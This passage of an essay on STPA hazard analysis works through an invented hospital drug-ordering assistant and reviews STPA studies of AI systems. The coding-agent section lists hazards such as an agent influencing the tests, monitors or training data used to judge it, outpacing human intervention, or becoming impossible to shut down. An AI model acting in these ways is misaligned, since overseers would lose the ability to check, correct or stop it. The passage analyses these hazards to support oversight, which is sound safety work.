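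The table shows some weaknesses even before the third step. The vendor can change the assistant's behaviour, but the doctors receive no feedback from the vendor. Nobody is responsible for deciding how old a weight can be before someone has to weigh the patient again. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology*, found similar gaps when they applied STPA to the health computer systems of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Recurring weaknesses included late or unused feedback and clinical rules with no clear owner.

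### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. To find them, the analyst asks of every control action whether a hazard follows if the controller withholds it, if the controller gives it, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, and if it stops too soon or goes on too long. An airliner's automatic brakes can cause a hazard in all four ways: by not braking on landing, braking during take-off, braking too late after touchdown, or releasing the wheels before the aircraft has slowed down.

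Each entry names the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because engineers would leave an action out of the design if it were always unsafe. Braking, for example, is safe on landing but dangerous during take-off.

| | Unsafe control action | How it is unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The assistant submits a draft with a dose outside the published range for the patient | Given | H-1 |
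| UCA-2 | The assistant submits no draft for a drug that the patient needs, when the doctor has asked for a complete set of orders | Withheld | H-2 |
| UCA-3 | The doctor approves a draft when the dose is outside the published range for the patient | Given | H-1 |
| UCA-4 | The doctor leaves a repeating order running after the patient's kidneys have begun to fail and the usual dose has become too high | Prolonged | H-1 |
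| UCA-5 | The pharmacist releases an urgent order after the time by which the patient needs the drug | Mistimed | H-2 |
| UCA-6 | The vendor updates the model before the hospital has tested the new version on its own kinds of order | Mistimed | H-1, H-2 |
| UCA-7 | Management gives the vendor full patient records when the vendor needs only error reports | Given | H-3 |

The context has to describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "The doctor approves the draft because she thinks the weight is recent" does not belong in this table, because her belief is a cause, and causes come in the next step.

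UCA-1 stays in the table even though a doctor and a pharmacist check every draft. In the earlier calculation, these two checks let only one wrong draft in 200 reach a patient, but STPA does not treat that as a reason to remove UCA-1. Leveson and Thomas argue that a safeguard may not work when needed, and that engineers would want to prevent the unsafe action anyway.

The analyst can also invert each of these entries into a constraint. For example, UCA-6 becomes the constraint that the vendor must not update the model until the hospital has tested the new version.

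Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives an action or does not, and an action it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the claim covers only the types, so the analyst still has to list the actions and think of the contexts in which each would be unsafe.

Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, finds the contexts more systematically by choosing the conditions that matter and going through their combinations. His example is a controller for train doors. Two conditions, whether the train is stopped at a platform and whether there is an emergency, give four combinations. If there is an emergency away from a platform, both opening the doors and keeping them shut are hazardous, so the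 engineers have to resolve the conflict. Ten yes-or-no conditions would give 1,024 combinations. The lists grow quickly even without this procedure. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

### Loss scenarios

A loss scenario describes the causal factors that could lead to an unsafe control action or a hazard. The analyst usually starts from an unsafe control action and works backwards to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, or received an unsafe instruction from another controller. Its way of choosing actions may have been wrong from the start, or may have become wrong as circumstances changed. Its process model may also differ from reality, in which case the analyst asks whether the feedback was incorrect or late,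 whether the controller misread or ignored it, and whether the designers provided it at all.

In one of Leveson and Thomas's scenarios, an aircraft has landed and is rolling along the runway. The anti-skid system releases and reapplies the brakes, and the wheel-speed signal briefly reads zero. According to the brake controller's process model, the aircraft has stopped, so the controller does not brake. A list of causes such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power" would not include this, because the scenario depends on how several working parts interact. Beginners can get stuck when building scenarios, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for them that should also help reviewers find gaps.

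The first hospital scenario explains how a doctor could come to approve an excessive dose (UCA-3), although nothing fails.

1. The assistant used to leave the dose blank if the recorded weight was more than a month old. Nobody had asked for this behaviour, which the model had acquired in training.
2. The doctors got used to it. When a draft included a dose, they assumed that the weight was recent and concentrated on checking other things.
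3. The vendor released a new version that left fewer blanks, as most of its customers wanted. The new version used the latest recorded weight, however old it was.
4. The ward had weighed a patient at 80 kg two months earlier, and he now weighed 60 kg. The published maximum for his drug was 1 mg per kilogram. The assistant drafted a dose of 80 mg, a third more than the maximum of 60 mg.
5. The doctor saw that the draft included a dose and approved it. The pharmacist compared the 80 mg with the 80 kg in the record and released the order.

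The weight in the record was correct on the date the ward took it. The assistant's arithmetic was right, the update did what the vendor intended, and the doctor and the pharmacist followed the hospital's rules. The doctor's process model had been accurate until the update, and she had no feedback that could have corrected it. Similarly, the staff at Moerdijk kept their old beliefs about the catalyst after it changed. An analyst would find this scenario by asking what a doctor might believe when approving an excessive dose, and then what keeps that belief up to date.

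The scenario leads to a design requirement that each draft show the date of the weight and that a conventional program block the dose if the weight is older than a limit set by management. The analyst records the links from this requirement to the scenario, UCA-3, H-1 and L-1, so that anyone who later wants to remove the block can see why it is there. The analyst must then analyze the new requirement too, because blocking a dose could delay an urgent drug (H-2). The doctor must therefore be able to enter a new weight immediately.

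Other scenarios begin with a controller doing the right thing. Suppose a doctor approves an order, notices that the dose is too high and corrects it, but the connection to the pharmacy fails before the correction arrives. The pharmacist sees only the signed original and releases it. The patient receives a dose outside the range (H-1) and may be injured (L-1), although the doctor's last action was safe. This scenario does involve a component failure, and it leads to two requirements: the pharmacy's computer must confirm every correction, and the doctor's screen must mark each correction as undelivered until the confirmation arrives.

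### What the fault tree did not contain

The hospital's fault tree contained an old weight, a confusion of units and two missed checks, all of which an STPA analyst can identify. The old weight and the confusion of units are possible causes of UCA-1, although none of the four questions prompts the analyst to think about units.

The tree could not have included some of the other findings, such as a drug arriving too late or a leaked record, because its top event was a wrong dose reaching the patient. An analyst could draw separate trees for these, but Thomas points out that fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and needs some other method to identify it. STPA also depends on people to name the losses, but it then prompts the analyst to ask about missing and late actions, which the tree for wrong doses did not.

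The repeating order, the lost correction and the model update all end in a wrong dose, so the tree could have contained them if the analyst had thought of them. The update would have been a common cause, because it makes wrong drafts more frequent and doctors less likely to notice them. Thomas reproduces part of a real tree, for an aircraft collision avoidance system, that includes a missing alert but omits an air traffic controller failing to notice one. STPA's standard list of causes includes correct feedback that a controller ignores, so it would probably have prompted the analyst to consider this. But gaps are easy to find in a finished tree, and an STPA of the same system might have had some too.

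The tree also gave the hospital an estimate that old weights account for three quarters of the risk. STPA does not provide such estimates. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the findings by the losses they lead to, but here that would rank five of the seven unsafe control actions equally, along with UCA-6.

### What machine learning changes

In conventional systems, each step of STPA corresponds to parts that engineers have designed. The steps need reinterpreting when the controller is a trained neural network, so *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The hospital's language model requires a similar reinterpretation.

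The losses and hazards change least, since an overdose is just as harmful whether a person or a model calculated it. The constraints are harder to enforce. With ordinary software, a programmer can turn a constraint into instructions, and a tester can check the program against it. Nobody wrote a rule for how the assistant should treat old weights. The vendor can train the model to follow such a rule, or add the rule to its standing instructions, but neither guarantees that the model will comply. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, therefore treat the model as an unreliable component and look for safeguards in the rest of the system. One such safeguard is the program that blocks doses based on old weights, which works because it is easy to check whether a weight is more than a month old. A program would have more difficulty enforcing a constraint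 that drafts must not mislead the doctor.

The control structure can include the assistant as a controller like any other. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists agents built on language models as possible controllers alongside people, teams and programs. But the assistant's process model is hard to inspect. An engineer can look up the variable that holds a patient's weight in an ordinary program, but a language model has no such variable. Researchers can recover some information from the activity inside a network, but not a complete and dependable account of what the model represents as true. If someone asks the assistant which weight it used, the answer can also be wrong. The hospital can test the assistant from the outside, for instance by changing the weight in a made-up record and seeing whether the dose changes, but the result may not hold for a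 record that is worded differently.

To search for unsafe control actions, the analyst has to be able to list the control actions. The list is short for automatic brakes, but the assistant writes text, so it could do something nobody thought to list. For example, it might add "weight confirmed" to a draft, and a doctor might rely on this. The four questions can't be applied to an action that isn't on the list. The contexts are also harder to list than they were for the train doors, because the assistant's output could depend on any phrase in the patient's record. The hospital could shorten the list of actions by allowing the assistant to fill in only the drug, dose, unit and time, but it would then lose any useful warnings the assistant might have written in its own words.

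Loss scenarios become harder to complete when the software is a learned model. For ordinary software, Leveson and Thomas distinguish between a flawed specification and a flawed implementation of a sound one. If the model learned a behaviour that nobody specified, the analyst may have no specification or implementation of that behaviour to examine. The analyst can foresee that the assistant might confuse milligrams with micrograms, and can require a separate check on units, even without being able to explain why the confusion would occur.

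Updates can invalidate work from every step after the first. When engineers replace a brake sensor, they can follow the recorded links to the scenarios that involve it and revise only those. An update to a language model might change any of its behaviour, so the links lead to almost everything in the analysis that concerns the assistant. Hong and colleagues include updates in the analysis by treating a change to the model or its instructions as a control action, which is unsafe if the developers don't assess it thoroughly first. UCA-6 does the same for the hospital.

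*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes two constraints on a model and its safeguards. The safeguards must always be adequate for the model's actual capabilities. If the model outgrows its safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model. These constraints are hard to satisfy because someone has to find out what the model can do after every update.

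Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. The hospital could run a fixed set of test orders after every update. A test order with a two-month-old weight would have exposed the change in the assistant's behaviour before any patient received a wrong dose. But someone would have had to know to include it. The doctors had never written down that they relied on the blanks, and an analyst would probably have found this out only by watching them work or asking how they checked a draft.

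## What STPA has found in AI systems

The drug-order assistant is an invented example, so it can show how STPA works but not whether the method finds anything worth knowing about a real AI system. Since 2022, researchers have applied STPA, or the ideas behind it, to fraud detection, a sepsis alarm, insulin dosing, image generators, a hiking app and the coding agents that AI companies use internally. None of their papers reports whether the predicted hazards later caused harm. Readers therefore have to judge the findings by how plausible they are and how easily someone could have reached them without STPA.

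### Leveson's lessons applied to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book to accidents and scandals involving AI. It recommends STPA but does not use it.

One of Dobbe's cases is an accident in which the technology worked as designed. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's automation was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe infers two constraints. The car must prevent long lapses of attention, and Tesla must either make the vision system detect such trucks or allow its use only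 where its errors cannot lead to a hazard.

In Dobbe's example of predictive policing, a model estimates where crime is likely. Engineers can adjust the model until its predictions pass a statistical test of fairness. But if the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. Nobody can find this feedback loop by testing the model alone. Dobbe would therefore draw the system boundary around the model, the sources of its data and the police who use its predictions.

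He also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of an automated risk classification. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe analyses the scandal using the four things that Leveson says every controller needs. The system observed families through data it should not have used, its model of them left out what a false accusation would do to them, and its goals included no constraint against accusing them unjustly. He thinks officials would have identified the hazard if they had included the effects on families in their model. That is easy to say in hindsight, and it takes no special method to foresee that a false accusation of fraud will hurt a family. The bigger problem may have been that officials didn't care enough about the harm.

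Dobbe's conclusion is more cautious. He warns that applying these methods to AI is not straightforward, because AI systems are so flexible that adequate process models and control structures are hard to write down. He also notes that the methods can entrench existing power, so the people who need protection should have a say in the design. He thinks system safety could also help people decide whether to use AI at all.

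### Three medical and creative systems

Rismani and colleagues, including Dobbe, then carried out the kind of analysis he had recommended. They chose three systems with very different models and spoke to people developing or using each system.

| System | Model | Material | Some of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression, a weighted sum of measurements; a doctor makes the decision | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published paper | Death or injury, the doctor's reputation, privacy |
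| Insulin dosing in an artificial pancreas, Canada | Reinforcement learning; nobody approves each dose | Monthly meetings for eight months with two researchers | Death or injury, comfort and autonomy, money |
| Image generators that artists use for storyboards | Large generative models | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Creativity, diversity, reputation |

In the sepsis case, the team found a hazard that an audit of the model would miss. Even if the model were accurate enough and treated different groups of babies equally well, a baby could die because a doctor misunderstood the alarm and ordered the blood test too late. The control structure helps an analyst trace such a mistake to its source. The people who collected the data may have left something out, the developers may have trained the model badly, or the doctor may not know what the alarm means. Each problem has a different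 remedy, and a different person would have to carry it out.

The team's observation about the alarm's role is less obvious than the risk of a doctor misreading the alarm, which someone at the hospital would probably have thought of anyway. The alarm is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it effectively becomes a controller whose instructions they carry out. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases, but doctors who must act on the alarm can no longer stop a false one from affecting the baby. Rismani and colleagues therefore advise analysts to draw more than one version of the control structure when a component can change roles.

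The team had more trouble with boundaries. Developers could choose the data and the design but had little control over what a model learned, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model was not much use. People can use image generators for almost anything, so "use of the demo" was too vague for an analyst to tell which hazards anyone could control. The team instead drew the boundary around making and publishing a single storyboard, where the artist chooses the prompt, filters screen the images, and someone decides whether to publish. This made the analysis manageable but excluded all other uses of the image generator.

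Most of the unsafe control actions were of familiar types. A pump might not release enough insulin, a developer might set a safety filter too loosely, or a team might receive the wrong safety requirements just before a launch. A conventional analysis would catch the faulty pump. Rismani and colleagues consider one class of loss scenario unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. Calling this unique seems too strong, since the catalyst at Moerdijk also changed while the safety tests stayed the same, and Leveson's theory already covered drift. The speed may be new, because a vendor can replace a model overnight.

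Some of the team's hazards also do not quite fit the definitions in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient" describes an act by one of the controllers, so it looks more like an unsafe control action than a state of the system. The team's guideline for other analysts includes a worked example about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. One hazard in the example is that the developers do not understand how the model makes its predictions, which is a possible cause of other problems. Listing causes among the hazards makes it harder to tell whether the list of hazards is complete.

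The team acknowledges that a diagram of control and feedback does not show collaboration or social influence well, that the analyst's values affect the results, and that three cases cannot represent all of AI. None of the three was an AI agent that carries out long tasks by itself. The team suggests that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists.

### A hiking app with 1,159 hazards

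Hong and colleagues listed 145 losses for an app that recommends hiking trails, although the guideline advises listing four to six and never more than ten. The app runs inside ChatGPT, follows its developers' instructions, and looks up trails in a database. The team chose it because it seemed harmless and had few safeguards. They used the language model GPT-4o for much of the listing, while people chose what to keep and merged similar entries.

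The team began with 20 stakeholder groups, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. From the 145 losses, the language model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The team merged these into 50 and designed controls for three: the app personalises its recommendations poorly, it has no central dashboard for monitoring its performance, and users cannot withdraw their consent to data collection.

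STPA was most useful when the team applied it to their own first design. They had added a dashboard so that an operator could see when the app was performing badly. Before anyone built it, they examined the controls in the new design and realised that nothing ensured that the operator would look at the dashboard regularly, notice a problem, or keep paying attention after many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for tracking down false ones, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

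The rest of the exercise shows how a long list can distract people. Another of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend a trail during dangerous conditions, which could get a hiker killed. The team designed controls for three hazards, and this was not one of them. They were illustrating a method and did not claim to have chosen the worst hazards, but a developer with 50 entries and little time could easily overlook a deadly one too. The entry "The system lacks a dashboard" also describes a missing solution instead of a dangerous state. To improve personalisation, the language model suggested connecting users' social media accounts, among other things, which would give the app more personal data to protect.

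Hong and colleagues say the analysis quickly became unmanageable and could feel like compliance paperwork. Language models have made it easy to list hazards, but people still have to decide which ones matter, and Hong and colleagues worry that developers without safety training will accept the model's suggestions too readily.

### Who is in charge of a coding agent?

In 2025, Mylius made an early application of STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, published in June 2026, applies STPA in more detail to an AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, a language-model program that writes and runs code with limited supervision. The agent can change the company's software, possibly including the software that trains and tests AI models. The analysts examined how the company could lose the ability to restrict,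 check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The company is a composite. The four analysts had no inside access, so they built it from the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and California and European Union laws. They assumed that the company protects its most sensitive systems, limits what some agents can do, uses other models to monitor them, and has people review code before it enters the shared codebase. They then looked for dangers that remained despite these safeguards.

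The analysts began with a relative of STPA called systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced in a 2015 thesis at MIT. Engineers use it to check a written description of a system for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback, usually before the system exists. It is suited to analyzing AI companies because outsiders have little information except descriptions. The analysts recorded 21 control relationships and found about 50 places where the description was incomplete or inconsistent.

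The published documents say a great deal about monitoring and access controls, and much less about who makes the decisions behind them. They mention four control actions without naming anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use
- assessing the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
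- pausing the model, restricting it, or sending its work to a weaker but more trusted model or to people
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

A similar gap affects the technical safeguards. The documents describe mechanisms that control access, block commands not on an approved list, test code for security problems, and confine the agent to a restricted environment. They do not name who writes the rules these mechanisms enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may approve many small exceptions that each seem reasonable, while nobody is responsible for noticing how permissive the whole system has become. An analyst using Rasmussen's account of drift would look for this kind of gap.

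The analysts also found an imbalance in authority. A senior safety officer can let employees start using a model before its full audit is complete, but the documents name nobody with a matching power to narrow its use. The study's table of control relationships weakens this finding a little, because it lists decisions by the same officer to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. Even so, no named person is required to pull a model back if confidence in it falls after people have started using it. Stopping work is disruptive, and employees who are unsure whether they have the authority to do it will probably wait for someone else to act.

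These are gaps in public documents, and the analysts note that the companies may have undisclosed internal owners. The count of 50 does not describe any one company. But outsiders cannot check unpublished arrangements, and two of the four actions without owners correspond to legal duties. The analysts therefore treat each gap that public evidence cannot settle as something a company should disclose.

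### Interventions that arrive too late

For the STPA itself, the analysts listed six things the company could lose: proprietary information, its ethical or safety standards, its reputation, revenue, its legal standing, or control over its own code and infrastructure. None of these losses is an injury to someone outside the company. The analysts explain that society is a separate stakeholder at a higher level, and that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too vague to produce requirements. This choice is defensible, but it means the company's interests determine what counts as a hazard. A regulator or a member of the public would probably start with a different list.

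The analysts derived eight hazards from these losses. For each hazard, they also derived constraints for preventing it, responding if it occurs, and recovering from any losses. The table summarises the constraints on the company's response.

| Hazard | What the company must do if it occurs |
|---|---|
| H-1: The agent has more permissions than its task requires | Detect and remove the extra permissions before the agent uses them |
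| H-2: The agent's work enters the company's systems without an effective independent check | Flag the work and stop it spreading until someone has checked it |
| H-3: Only automated tools filter the monitoring data before a person sees it | Give that person the unfiltered data |
| H-4: The safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy | Strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model |
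| H-5: The task is beyond what the company has validated the agent for | Stop the task or supervise it more closely |
| H-6: The agent acts faster than people can detect a problem and intervene | Slow the agent down or hold back its work |
| H-7: The agent has influenced the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | Set these aside until independent replacements exist |
| H-8: Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown | Restore the ability to shut it down before it continues any safety-relevant work |

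The control structure is much simpler than the one in the STECA. Its three controllers are an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent, and the process they control is the company's codebase. The controllers have seven control actions between them, and the analysts list 22 ways these could be unsafe. In the one they discuss most fully, the oversight team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The stop command works but comes too late, either because the warning reached the team slowly or because the team recognised the danger but then had to follow a slow approval procedure.

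Such delays can add up to hours. Suppose an agent works for four hours and makes a dangerous change after ten minutes. If a person sees the case 30 minutes after the session ends, and the oversight team needs another 20 minutes to decide, the stop comes four hours and 40 minutes after the change. OpenAI has published a figure of about 30 minutes for its review delay, and the other numbers are invented. Halving the review delay would save only 15 minutes. Holding back the agent's changes until someone has reviewed them, one of the responses listed for H-6, would help much more, but it would also slow down the engineers who use the agent to save time.

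An unnecessary stop can also be dangerous. If the oversight team interrupts an agent that is working normally, engineers may trust the team less and be slower to cooperate when the danger is real. In other scenarios, each controller assumes that another is dealing with the problem, or the company reacts so strongly to one incident that it starts making the opposite mistake. The company therefore has reason to record false alarms and their effects, as well as missed dangers.

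The analysts used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which they checked, and then used a separate instance of the model to group them into a few dozen general types. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They also acknowledge that other analysts might have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. Without operational data, they could not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice, and they declined to rank them. They also used FRAM, a method for studying how ordinary variations in work combine into accidents, and found it harder than STPA to adapt to AI.

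The study concludes that tests of the model alone would not have produced these findings. This is very likely true, since a test of a model's abilities would not normally reveal who has the authority to switch it off. It would be harder to show that another hazard analysis would have missed them, and the analysts ruled out fault trees and event trees on theoretical grounds without trying them.

### Is AI a special case?

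In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is not the exception many of its developers think it is. The title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of a model's performance. Their evidence comes mainly from past disasters, including Chernobyl, the loss of Challenger and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They find the same conditions in AI companies as in those disasters: people underestimate risks, are always in a rush, avoid reporting bad news, and have incentives to put growth before safety. They also think companies confuse safe components with safe systems and leave users to catch the AI's mistakes. For example, if a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the nurse meant to check its advice will get the blame.

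Developers often specify a model's behaviour through examples instead of written requirements, which is still a difficulty for STPA. This went wrong in one of Kroll and colleagues' cases, where developers trained a model to identify patients who needed extra care and used the past cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of how ill they were. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their measure would cause it.

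Leveson's theory can describe this case well. The safety constraint is that equally ill patients should have equal access to extra care, but the feedback measured spending instead of illness. An analyst could have found the problem by asking what the cost data represented, without knowing how the model worked internally. But the analysis works here because someone can state the constraint in a sentence. It is much harder to state everything a general-purpose assistant should and should not do, and an analyst who cannot do so will have trouble deciding which of its outputs are unsafe.

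Kroll and colleagues blame some of this difficulty on developers, many of whom, they argue, have stopped writing requirements because they believe machine learning is a wholly new kind of software. Like Leveson, they add that components can meet their specifications and still interact dangerously. This is a good argument for analysing the organisation and the surrounding system, but it does not give an analyst a way to write the missing requirements for the model.

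Kroll and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to borrow the "error budget" from engineers who keep large websites running. An error budget limits how much failure the company will accept, and once a service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Managers agree to the limit in advance, and although they can usually override it, the engineers deliberately make this difficult. A similar commitment could help with the missing authority to narrow a model's use, because the company would decide in advance when to pull back, before it was under pressure to continue. Kroll and colleagues caution that error budgets work partly because companies want their websites to be reliable anyway. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they expect that the pressure will have to come from outside, for example from regulators.

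### Standards that mention STPA

According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the standards that mention STPA include ISO/PAS 21448, which covers automated car functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, and the aviation document DO-356A. In March 2025 SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, published J3307, a standard for STPA itself, meant for all industries. Engineers have also proposed ways to combine STPA with ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in cars. A standard can mention a method without requiring it, so these references are better evidence that STPA is acceptable in those industries than that it is compulsory.

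General-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard that could mention STPA. The study's analysts expect it to need new standards, because even technology-neutral ones in development, such as IEC 63187, do not seem to cover its risks fully. California's law and the European Union's code of practice require developers to assess severe risks, but the analysts find that neither defines loss of control clearly enough for consistent oversight.

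They recommend that regulators also ask for regular figures on how well the safeguards work, such as the share of agent activity that is monitored, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could expose security weaknesses. The auditor could then check whether a company's interventions arrive too late.

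## The case for probabilistic and event-based methods

The analysts who studied the coding agent ruled out fault trees and event trees on theoretical grounds. Defenders of the older methods reject those grounds but disagree about which parts of the methods to defend. Peter Ladkin, who studies transport accidents at the University of Bielefeld, thinks the ordinary idea of a cause already covers what Leveson wants to add. He is wary of assigning probabilities to fault trees because the calculations often assume that events are independent when they are not. George Apostolakis, a risk analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks engineers need those probabilities to decide what to fix.

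### What counts as a cause

Leveson says chains of events leave out design flaws and feedback, but whether they do depends on what an analyst means by a cause. Ladkin's chapter *Unfall-Analyse* ("Accident Analysis") starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The philosopher David Lewis turned this into a formal definition in 1973. Under his definition, A was a causal factor in B if B does not happen in any of the histories that are most like the real one except that A did not happen.

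On this definition, a cause does not have to be a failure. Kletz's reactor would not have overheated without the instruction to freeze the controls after any alarm, so the instruction was a cause of the accident, although nothing broke. Ladkin makes the same point about programs in general and concludes that debugging is a form of causal analysis.

He and his colleagues built a method of accident investigation, Why-Because Analysis, on this definition. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis* gives the steps:

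1. List the facts that might have contributed to the accident.
2. Decide which of them make up the accident itself, such as the deaths and the damage.
3. Take a fact A and a later fact B. Suppose that A had not occurred but everything else had stayed the same. If B would not have occurred, A is a necessary causal factor in B. If B would or could still have occurred, it is not.
4. Draw an arrow from each causal factor to its effect, working back from the accident.
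5. Refine the list and the graph, and record the reasons for each decision.

An accident report usually yields between 20 and 150 relevant facts. Analysts use common sense to decide which pairs to test, and in Ladkin's experience the number of tests is two to ten times the number of facts. For 50 facts, that means 100 to 500 tests, whereas testing every ordered pair would take 2,450.

Ladkin's main example is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in September 1993. None of the brakes worked for about nine seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two people died. The official statement of cause blamed the crew's decisions and mentioned the design of the braking systems. It did not mention the bank, although the body of the report did. But in Ladkin and Michael Höhl's graph, almost everything passed through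 the collision with the bank, which had two immediate causes: the aircraft had overrun the runway, and the airport authority had built a bank there for its radio equipment.

This is a good answer to the complaint that event-based analysis stops at the operator, because here a purely causal test led from the pilots to the airport authority. But Ladkin and Höhl took all their facts from the official report. If the investigators had not recorded why the bank was there, the test could not have revealed the reason. Leveson's objection still holds in the form it took after the Cali crash, which is that the method can check the facts an analyst has but does not prompt the analyst to look for missing ones.

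A Why-Because Graph cannot contain loops, so feedback requires another kind of diagram. For a system in operation, Ladkin draws arrows between quantities as well as events. In a pressure tank, rising pressure opens a vent, and the open vent lowers the pressure. He claims that these influences also fit Lewis's definition, but leaves the proof as an exercise. The claim is plausible. If the hospital's assistant had made more mistakes, the doctors would have read its drafts more carefully, which is an ordinary causal statement in Lewis's sense.

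The test works less well when two conditions are each enough to produce the same result. At Bhopal, the scrubber was out of service, and it was also too weak for the pressure of the gas. The gas could still have escaped if the scrubber had been running, and would still have escaped if it had been strong enough but off, so neither condition was a causal factor according to step 3. An analyst can solve this by combining them into one fact, that the plant had no adequate scrubber in service, but has to notice the problem first. Ladkin's research group, RVS, says that the test has withstood detailed philosophical criticism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple definition of this kind. Investigators can probably still use the test despite the exceptions.

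Ladkin asked why Leveson had announced a new conception of causality instead of choosing another word. In *The bomb again*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2013) answered that an idea is not adequate for modern engineering because it was adequate 250 years ago. She argued that computers require new concepts, as exploding steam engines had required a new science, thermodynamics. She added that STAMP is not really new, since it applies systems theory to safety and includes the older models as a subset.

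This is a reason for engineers to look for more kinds of causes, but it doesn't identify a cause that Lewis's definition excludes. Leveson would need such a cause to show that the concept itself is out of date. Ladkin had also said the two methods were compatible, so little of the disagreement about causation remains.

They disagree more about organisations. Ladkin described a comparison of the two methods on a derailment at Brühl, in Germany. The STAMP analysis highlighted missing feedback at the German railway company. Ladkin thought this would not have helped, because the company was hierarchical, had worked that way for over a century and could give its reasons. He would leave such matters to social scientists. The company's long experience is some evidence that its hierarchy worked, but an investigator who takes the hierarchy for granted cannot find out whether it contributed to the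 derailment.

### The pressure tank

Much of the case against fault trees consists of accidents or scenarios that a particular tree left out. Defenders reply that a better analyst would have drawn a better tree. Their favourite example comes from the *Fault Tree Handbook*, in which Vesely and colleagues analyse a tank that can burst under pressure. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014), another post to the mailing list, Ladkin recalls that Leveson redid this analysis in 1995, two other authors in 1999, and his own group in 2000. He considers his group's tree obviously more complete than the others and notes that nobody had improved on it in the fourteen years since.

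Ladkin's group began with a diagram of causes, which an analyst can later convert into a fault tree by fixed rules. *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, a later chapter on the same example, shows the procedure. Ladkin first identifies what determines the pressure: the quantity of the product, its temperature and the volume available to it. Opening a vent in effect increases the volume. The original tank has two vents but nothing that opens them when the pressure rises, so he adds the controls. A sensor signals high pressure to a computer, which opens one vent, and to a warning light, which prompts an operator to open the other. He then breaks the causal links one at a time and checks whether the tank could still burst.

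In the venting system Ladkin describes, the same sensor triggers both the computer and the warning light. If it fails to register the pressure, neither vent opens, yet Ladkin concludes that no single failure can defeat the system. Fault tree analysts have long known to look for this kind of common cause failure, but the analysis omits it.

The example supports Ladkin's claim that a poor fault tree does not refute the method. But the trees improved because someone first modelled the control loops, which is much of what Leveson recommends. In the slides *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, she complains that a fault tree is the result of an analysis and not a model of the system. Ladkin's own procedure suggests that she is right and that the remedy is to draw a model first.

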